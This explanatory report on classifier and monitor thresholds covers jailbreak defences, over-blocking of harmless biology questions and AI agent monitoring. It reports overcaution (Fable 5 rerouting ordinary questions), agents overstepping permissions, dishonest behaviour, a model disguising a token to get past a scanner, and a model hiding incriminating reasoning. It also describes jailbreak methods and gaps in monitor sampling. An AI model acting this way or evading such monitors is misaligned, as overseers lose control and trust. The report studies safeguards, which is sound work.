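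A classifier that flags misuse can often have a lower threshold than one that blocks it, because the company can rank the flags, run a second check on them or wait for more evidence about the same account. A blocking classifier has to act within seconds, often before the model has finished its answer.

A flag raised after the user has read an answer can only lead the company to close the account or warn somebody. Flagging is therefore most useful against misuse that takes many conversations, and much less useful when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

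### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a field, so someone without training could use it to get through a long technical process one question at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's defence against universal jailbreaks used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

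The constitution in the name is a list of rules in plain language for what the classifiers should allow and block. The researchers had a language model write harmful and harmless examples for these rules, added translated, paraphrased and disguised versions, and trained two classifiers on the result. One scores the user's prompt. The other rescores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer once the score exceeds a threshold.

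The team designed the first version to prioritize catching attacks, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An estimated 183 active participants then spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. This was a strong result, but the refusal rate was too high for a commercial product.

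An improved version for the same kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic. In a sample of the participants' earlier attacks, fewer succeeded against it than against the first version. Since refusals and successful attacks both fell, the new classifiers must have been better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least on those attacks, which the participants had no chance to adapt to the new version. Sharma and colleagues attribute the lower refusal rate to a much longer list of permitted content, more varied training data and new thresholds.

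Later work usually cites an even lower figure from a third version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It refused 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But it covered only chemical weapons, so the fall from 44% to 0.38% partly reflects a narrower task.

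The researchers used a version of the Neyman-Pearson rule to set thresholds for the two classifiers. They tried many pairs of thresholds and picked the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding any of three limits on false positives. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points above that of the unguarded model. On single questions from the same collection, it could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tests whether models refuse too readily, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points. Refusals were more noticeable among questions about chemistry, but an average over all traffic hides this.

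Anthropic's researchers continued to attack this design and found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across harmless text, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, which the classifier that checked only the answer would miss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor meant to address these weaknesses, called an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with its question.

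They compared four systems by how often attackers found a serious jailbreak, meaning one that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
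| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's first stage is a probe, like Google DeepMind's for Gemini, and takes almost no computing power to run. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The system combined the two scores and would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the first had flagged. (The researchers ran the system in the background, where it recorded its decisions without acting on them.) Anthropic compares the first stage to an employee who takes a doubtful request to a manager instead of turning the customer away. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time, so the threshold there can be low.

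According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's first stage is a fast classifier that determines whether the content concerns biology at all, and a second classifier that uses more compute runs only if it does. Anthropic's first stage instead looks directly for jailbreak attempts.

Refusals fell less than the headline comparison suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The larger gain is in cost, since the final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, down from about 24% if the previous generation still added that much.

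The evidence that the final system is also harder to break is encouraging but limited. If it were no better than the last generation, 3.7 serious jailbreaks would be expected in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The first attack took 30 hours to find, and no participant found a universal jailbreak. However, experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools, after the programme's participants had found none.

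### Claude Fable 5 and the harmless questions it rerouted

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). When one of these classifiers flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Behold Mythos!* reports that customers could choose to have flagged requests refused instead.

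Passing a request to a weaker model harms an innocent user less than refusing it, which justifies a lower threshold. In the transcript example, where a miss was 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold was 2.27. If rerouting makes each false alarm only a tenth as harmful, the best threshold falls by ln(10) / 3, or 0.77, to 1.50. False alarms then rise from about 11,600 a day to 66,800, but the company may still be right to accept them because each does less harm.

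At launch, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, called this approach "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that it would reroute some legitimate scientific and security work. The 5% is hard to compare with the earlier classifier's 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new classifiers covered more subjects. If a session has 20 exchanges and errors are independent, a rate of 0.05% per exchange affects about 1% of sessions.

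Some of the rerouted questions were plainly harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" the day after its release, the question went to the weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

Researchers complained most loudly about a different safeguard. Anthropic had planned to degrade Fable 5's answers, without telling the user, when a prompt seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and critics objected that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would openly switch such users to Opus 4.8 instead.

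Secrecy would also have made false alarms harder to count. User complaints are one of the few ways a company learns that its classifier has flagged a harmless request, and a user who gets a worse answer without a notice will probably blame the model rather than the classifier.

#### An outside measurement

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test that names no author, put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The questions came from MMLU, a public set of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%:

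| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how long the body takes to restore a chemical in muscle after exercise.

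The 36% is consistent with Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, because the tester chose half of the subjects from biology, chemistry and medicine. A test with only mathematics and philosophy questions would have given 0%, and one with only high-school biology 100%. The test shows that false alarms were spread unevenly across subjects. An average of 5% over all sessions can mean that most people never see a notice while a biology teacher sees one almost every time.

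With 15 questions per subject, the differences between subjects are less certain. The classifiers blocked more high-school biology than virology, and the tester concluded that they block basic teaching material more readily than the field where they are meant to prevent misuse. But if the true rates were equal, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The results also describe the classifiers only at the time of the test, and Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time without changing the model. In Claude Code, a block appeared as an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8, and one such error can stop a larger automated job, so a false alarm was more disruptive there than in a chat window.

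#### Why Anthropic set the thresholds so low

Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had intentionally released the model with almost all biology queries blocked. On this account, the classifier was working as intended when it blocked a question about giraffes, because the question was about biology. The block was a false alarm only from the user's point of view, since the question could not have helped anyone make a weapon.

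Anthropic gave three main reasons for using a broad classifier. The first was that it thought missing misuse could be catastrophic, because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. The second was that dangerous and beneficial work look alike. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, had to isolate toxic parts of snake venom. Skilled attackers can therefore present their work as ordinary research. The third was that a broad classifier was quick to build, while developing a more precise one would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

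The last argument is strong for most users, who got the model sooner and rarely triggered the classifier, but weaker for biologists, who triggered it constantly and gained little from an early release. The cost rule adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them, so a threshold can minimise total harm and still do one profession more harm than good.

Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's margin in cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also protects against jailbreaks, because a disguise that makes a dangerous request look somewhat safer may still leave it inside the blocked band. In the transcript example, suppose a disguise lowers the mean score of harmful transcripts from 3 to 2. Recall then falls from 38% to 10% at a threshold of 3.3,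 but only from 98% to 84% at a threshold of 1, which produces 158,600 false alarms a day.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that can also be legitimate, such as testing a client's defences by breaking in. Benign uses, such as debugging, should pass. Low-risk uses fall in between and help defenders more often than attackers. An example is finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects many low-risk requests to pass but still blocks a large share of them as part of its safety margin.

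#### How the classifiers changed after the launch

The first change made false alarms more common. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both new models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

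Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could do as well. If so, many programmers had harmless requests flagged because of a miss that did no harm in itself. But the company had already lost the use of both models for 19 days because of that miss. A developer who faces such consequences has reason to set a lower threshold than the danger of the requests alone would justify.

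On 7 August, Anthropic released a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. Its staff had rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly pass. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (by then Opus 5), so professional biologists still can't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

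Fable 5.1, released in September, has cybersecurity safeguards that produce 60% fewer false positives, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of this reduction comes from a new policy that lets users ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Because these requests no longer count as dangerous, letting them through doesn't require a better classifier. Anthropic was also under commercial pressure. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions.

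Anthropic gives percentages for the reduction in interventions but not for the change in recall. It says only that it verified that the new biology classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% reduction in biology interventions doesn't measure the change in recall. If ten of every 10,000 previously rerouted biology requests were harmful, the 8,500 that now pass could include all ten or none.

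### Flagging conversations for later review

In October 2026, Anthropic described a system called self-assessment, which had been running since June on a large share of Claude's traffic. After Claude has answered, the system prompts it to judge whether the conversation involves harmful activity. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessment can include the reason for a flag, the type of harm, a priority level and whether Claude refused. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't block anything, so Anthropic still uses its real-time classifiers for blocking.

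On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its reported false-positive rate is 1%, which would be high for a classifier that blocks conversations. It would block about 10,000 harmless conversations in every million, while the final Constitutional Classifiers system refused 500 of every million exchanges. If the classifier only flags conversations, those 10,000 are a problem only if people have to read them.

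The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it isn't recall in the usual sense. Suppose the expensive classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and makes no false alarms. If self-assessment catches 78% of those and none of the rest, its recall is 62%, but if it also catches all of the rest, its recall is 82%. The false-positive rate has the same weakness if Anthropic measured it against the same classifier, because a correct flag on a conversation the expensive classifier missed would count as a false alarm.

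Purely for illustration, if one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the 78% and 1% were the true recall and false-positive rate, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and self-assessment would flag 78 of them. It would also flag 9,999 harmless conversations, so precision would be 78 / 10,077, or about 0.8%. A reviewer would have to read about 129 flagged conversations to find a harmful one. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, precision would be about 7%.

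Claude itself is also an unusual detector. It has already read the whole conversation, so the assessment takes little extra compute, and it may identify what it was helping with more accurately than a small classifier would. But a user who deceived Claude into answering may also have deceived it about the request's purpose, and its assessment could then repeat the mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade its safeguards.

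#### Priority levels and accounts

A priority level lets reviewers start with the flags that matter most. Suppose that 20 of the 100 harmful conversations are high-priority and that self-assessment flags 94% of those, or about 19. If it also marks one in 20 of its false alarms as high-priority, the urgent queue contains about 519 conversations, and one in 27 is harmful. A team that can read 500 conversations a day could read nearly all of them. The other 59 correct flags would be in a queue with about 9,500 false ones, and most would probably go unread.

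How well sorting by priority works depends on how often harmless conversations get a high priority. This is unclear from the reported figures, because the 1% could refer to all flags or only to high-priority ones. If 1% of harmless conversations get a high priority, the urgent queue contains about 10,000 false alarms and sorting has achieved very little.

Reviewers can also look at all of an account's conversations together. At the rates above, a flag is 78 times as likely on a harmful conversation as on a harmless one. If an account's two flagged conversations are either both harmful or both harmless, and the classifier's errors are independent, the second flag raises the probability of harm from 0.8% to about 38%. But a virologist's false alarms are not independent, so the probability for her account could be far lower.

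Evidence beyond the subject of a request can help distinguish misuse from legitimate research. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on *New York Times* reporting, one scientist asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for modifying the chikungunya virus. The study would have examined how the virus spreads and evades the immune system, which can be legitimate research. Anthropic closed several accounts because the users had also hidden their locations and tried to conceal the purpose of their work. An ordinary virologist has little reason to hide her location, so this evidence is more independent of the subject matter than a second flag for virology. Anthropic still does not know whether these users meant any harm.

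Most decisions about accounts can't get this much attention. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, about 63,000 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,300 reviewers working eight hours every day. Software presumably makes or prepares most of these decisions, and when it raises a false alarm, a user loses the whole account.

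### When to tell the police

After flagging, reviewing and banning a user, a company may still have to decide whether to report them. That decision needs its own threshold, and a Canadian case shows how much can depend on it.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and banned it without telling the police. OpenAI confirmed this in a letter to a Canadian minister. Its automated misuse detection had flagged the account, and human reviewers had considered both banning it and referring it to the police, but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

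The detector worked in this case, and people read the alarm and acted on it, but the reviewers judged the danger to be below the threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that she opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect until the police named her, so the ban had less effect than the company intended. Grouping alarms by account helps only if the company can tell that two accounts belong to the same person.

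OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, according to DW. By 26 February, the company had changed its policy and said that the new rules would have led to a referral, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The company's statement is weak evidence for the new threshold, because anyone who rewrites a rule after a known case can make it catch that case, just as a threshold nearly always looks good on the data used to choose it.

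Judging either the old threshold or the new one requires knowing how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. Suppose that one in 1,000 such users was preparing an attack. To minimize expected harm, the company should refer all of them if failing to report the attacker is more than 999 times as bad as a needless report. Many people would accept that ratio for a mass shooting. But a report does not always prevent an attack, which makes failing to report less harmful on average. Needless reports also send the police to people who were writing fiction or venting their anger, which harms those people and takes up officers' time. If the share is one in a million instead, failing to report the attacker would have to be almost a million times as bad as a needless report to justify referring everyone.

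In a case with a different outcome, Anthropic reported a user to the police. A Florida woman used Claude as a diary, and its safety systems flagged an entry for a human reviewer, who judged it a credible threat. According to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*, deputies detained her at home, and she faces a charge of making a written threat. Nobody was hurt, but that doesn't show whether the report prevented an attack or concerned someone who would never have carried one out, so false alarms that lead to a report are almost as hard to recognise as missed threats.

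British Columbia has since sued OpenAI and Altman over the shooting, and Florida has sued them over other harms. Lawsuits over misses give companies a reason to lower their thresholds for referral. Users a company wrongly reports may have more trouble getting their losses noticed, much like the biologists whose questions went to a weaker model.

### Traffic that the classifiers never scored

A threshold has no effect on conversations that bypass the classifier. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them,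 but Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors' checks could not have stopped people seeking chemical or biological weapons.

The final Constitutional Classifiers system would have stopped about 66,500 of these exchanges at a refusal rate of 0.05%. Most would presumably have been false alarms. But contractors who test a model's safety may ask for dangerous material as part of their job, so both the refusal rate and the number of real attempts at misuse are hard to guess.

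The equation for the share of events caught therefore needs another factor:

share of events caught = share of events on monitored traffic × recall × share of correct alarms that people heed.

With a blocking classifier, the last factor is close to 1 because the software acts on every alarm. Suppose such a classifier catches 90% of harmful exchanges where it runs, but one in ten harmful exchanges happens where it doesn't run. It then catches 81% of all harmful exchanges, although a test on ordinary traffic would still show 90% recall.

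## Thresholds for monitors that detect misaligned behaviour by AI agents

Unlike a misuse classifier, a misalignment monitor has to compare what an agent did with what its user allowed. Deleting a colleague's old files may deserve a low score if the user asked for it, but a high score if the user asked only for a list of them. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, which runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, flags actions that depart from the user's intent or break company policy, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

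Monitors can use several kinds of evidence:

- Actions are the commands an agent runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. An agent can't do damage without acting, but an action may reveal a plan only when the plan is already under way.
- Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what the model writes for itself before it acts. It can reveal an intention early, provided that the model writes the intention down.
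- Activations are the numbers inside the model that a probe, like Google DeepMind's for Gemini, turns into a score. The score comes without an explanation, so a reviewer still has to find out what the agent did.

A monitor may output a yes or no, a score, or a severity grade with a written explanation. As with misuse classifiers, some monitors block actions and others flag them afterwards. A blocking monitor has to assess an action before its consequences are visible. One that flags afterwards can use the whole session but can't undo a deletion.

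### Approval prompts

The user can also serve as the monitor. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked most users to approve commands and file changes before carrying them out. Each request is in effect an alarm, and its threshold is so low that almost any action with consequences sets it off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

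An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are tired, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides on actions in the user's place. The published totals imply the following results:

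| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with alarm fatigue, but testers who approve everything unread reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so differences between testers may explain part of it. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. The simulated reviewer in Turan's study caught every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity, which made it far more reliable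 than these testers were at any point in a session.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, and had little to lose from a bad command. Engineers working on a live system may well read more carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on these, so the comparison has to be read together with the classifier's false-positive rate.

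Many users had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. If a dangerous command matches such a rule, the user gets no prompt, so the result is a miss, where otherwise it might have been an ignored alarm. The same problem arises when hospital staff turn alarms off.

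### A classifier in the user's place

Auto mode lets some actions through without a check, such as reading files and editing code inside the project. A language model judges most of the rest in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons step by step about the same evidence in the second stage before deciding.

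Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions and 1,000 staged attempts to send data to an outsider. An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password the agent happened to find.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Staged data thefts missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
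| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct alarms for overeager actions. Under the normal model, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. If Anthropic had instead raised the first stage's threshold until it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, the classifier would have caught about 59% of the overeager actions rather than 83%.

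The 17% rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They leave out actions that nobody noticed, so verification bias may make the classifier look better than it is.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated something in the session as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history. Lowering the threshold for how dangerous an action looks would prevent few of these errors. Requiring clearer permission would help, but it would also block more actions that users had asked for. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix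 whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Choosing the classifier's inputs involves a similar compromise. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could make a wrong decision look right, and the output of its tools, which could contain an attacker's instructions. Putting both back made the classifier worse on the overeager cases. A version without the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

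A false alarm does little harm in auto mode, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A miss can do much more harm. Inside Anthropic, the classifier blocked an agent that was about to end processes on roughly 2,000 computing units and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors. This difference in harm favours a low threshold. But if blocks become too frequent, users may go back to skipping the checks, and the classifier would then catch nothing in their sessions.

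Frequent blocks do not prove that a classifier is useful. Anthropic writes that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and 26 harmless actions per session, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if no agent attempted anything dangerous.

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted staged attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the change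 also works on new attacks. But the announcement gives no false-positive rate for the new version, so some of the gain may come from flagging more actions overall, including harmless ones.

Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who leave it on manual may do different work from those who use auto mode. The comparison also omits sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

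### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

Anthropic's staff use agents heavily, and its monitors read part of the record afterwards. The company described this system in August 2026 in section 2.23 of a 186-page report on the risks from its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the monitors check:

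| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---:|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

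Claude Opus 4.6 reads only the outputs, and the newer Opus 4.8 reads prompts and outputs together. A second stage filters out false positives, and researchers read the about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's successive steps) that remain each week. That is about seven a day, close to the rate of moderate-severity alerts from OpenAI's monitor.

Sampling limits what the monitors can catch, whatever their threshold. Suppose an incident includes ten outputs in which the harm is visible, and a monitor detects harm in any output it reads. If it reads a random 25% of outputs, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one of the ten, but the chance falls to 2% if it reads only 0.2%. Lowering the threshold would not improve that chance, but reading 2% of outputs would raise it to 18%.

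Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is, all of these incidents occurred in traffic that the monitors sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

#### Lesser violations in the queue

Even a monitor without false alarms can fill the reviewers' queue. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that offline monitoring found attempts to get around a restriction in less than 0.01% of outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%.

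If a company's agents produced ten million outputs a week and the true rates were exactly at these limits, the agents would get around a restriction about 1,000 times a week and behave dishonestly about 20 times. If all 1,020 cases went into one queue in random order, a team that reads 50 a week would see about one dishonest case a week, even though every alarm was correct.

The company can grade cases by severity so that reviewers see the dishonest ones first, and it can set a separate threshold for each kind of conduct. But the grade can be wrong, and a serious plan may at first look like a minor violation. For example, an agent may turn off a log to save disk space or to hide what it does next.

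According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, one of Anthropic's arguments for its low estimate of the risk from misaligned models is that a model would have to think about a catastrophic plan so often that monitoring would catch it at least once. Thezvi doubts that such thoughts would stand out from the milder misalignment that the company already detects and tolerates, which would weaken the argument.

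The argument also depends on how often the warning signs occur. If a monitor samples 0.2% of outputs and detects half of the signs in them, each sign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a flag. A model would have to produce about 3,000 independent signs for a 95% chance of at least one flag. With full sampling, five would be enough. An absence of flags can therefore be good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave throughout its work, but it is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't misbehave in rare situations.

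#### How the monitoring was tested

In February and March 2026, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. ai.rud.is reports that the exercise exposed several new weaknesses and that Anthropic has fixed some of them. The monitoring also did not cover all use of agents, and there were simple ways to disable it. Anthropic withheld the details from the public version of its report to keep them out of search engines and training data.

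An attack of this kind can show that a monitor fails, but it doesn't measure recall for ordinary misconduct. The figure of 50 trajectories a week doesn't measure it either, because the filter could pass on that many whether it had removed only false alarms or many real violations as well.

There are also other checks besides the monitors. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists monitoring of proposed code changes, security monitoring, and informal monitoring by staff as they work. If a person finds a problem in one of these ways, comparing the records can reveal that the automatic system missed it.

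### OpenAI's monitoring of whole sessions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, a security scanner blocked it because its code contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the code ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

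OpenAI paused use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Reading the whole trajectory helps because weak evidence adds up, as it does across several transcripts from one user. Suppose each of ten steps is three times as likely from an agent evading a restriction as from one that isn't. No single step would stand out, but if the steps are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is about 59,000.

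False alarms are also more likely in long sessions. If the monitor checks a harmless session 1,000 times, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt 63% of such sessions. OpenAI made its first version of the monitor deliberately conservative, and says it has since reduced needless interruptions without weakening the safeguards. To confirm that, one would need to know the monitor's recall before and after the change.

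OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine if the command had not timed out. The replays were a sensible first test, but the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so success on the replays is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch new kinds of misconduct.

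The user who receives the alarm also wants the task finished. Claude Code's users approved 97% of their permission prompts, and OpenAI's users could also start approving almost everything if most pauses were needless. Users have more reason to look closely at pauses that are rare and usually justified.

#### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all tool-using work that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, does for outside users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this monitoring takes significant computing power and resembles the company's internal system. Full coverage avoids the misses that sampling causes, but it also exposes more harmless actions to false alarms.

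OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. However, OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning text, which the monitors read.

The lower count could therefore reflect better behaviour or more missed violations. Suppose Sol committed 100 violations and the monitor flagged 80 of them. If the monitor then flagged 40 violations by Astra, Astra could have committed 50 at the same recall of 80%, or 100 at a recall of 40%. OpenAI also has evidence from a new set of alignment tests that Astra behaves better, while its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try. Better behaviour is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the fall, but the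 flag count alone can't establish this.

If a new model's reasoning contains fewer signs of misbehaviour, the monitor will give its violations lower scores, and a threshold that caught most of the old model's violations will miss more of the new one's. Developers therefore have to measure recall again for each model. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives a recall or false-positive rate for its monitor.

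### Too few real cases

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or one in 120 million. At that base rate, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 120 million or lower for half of its alarms to be correct. The first scan flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, or 2.3 million for every incident. The base rate would be higher among agents that actually had internet access, which is one reason to choose carefully which traffic to search.

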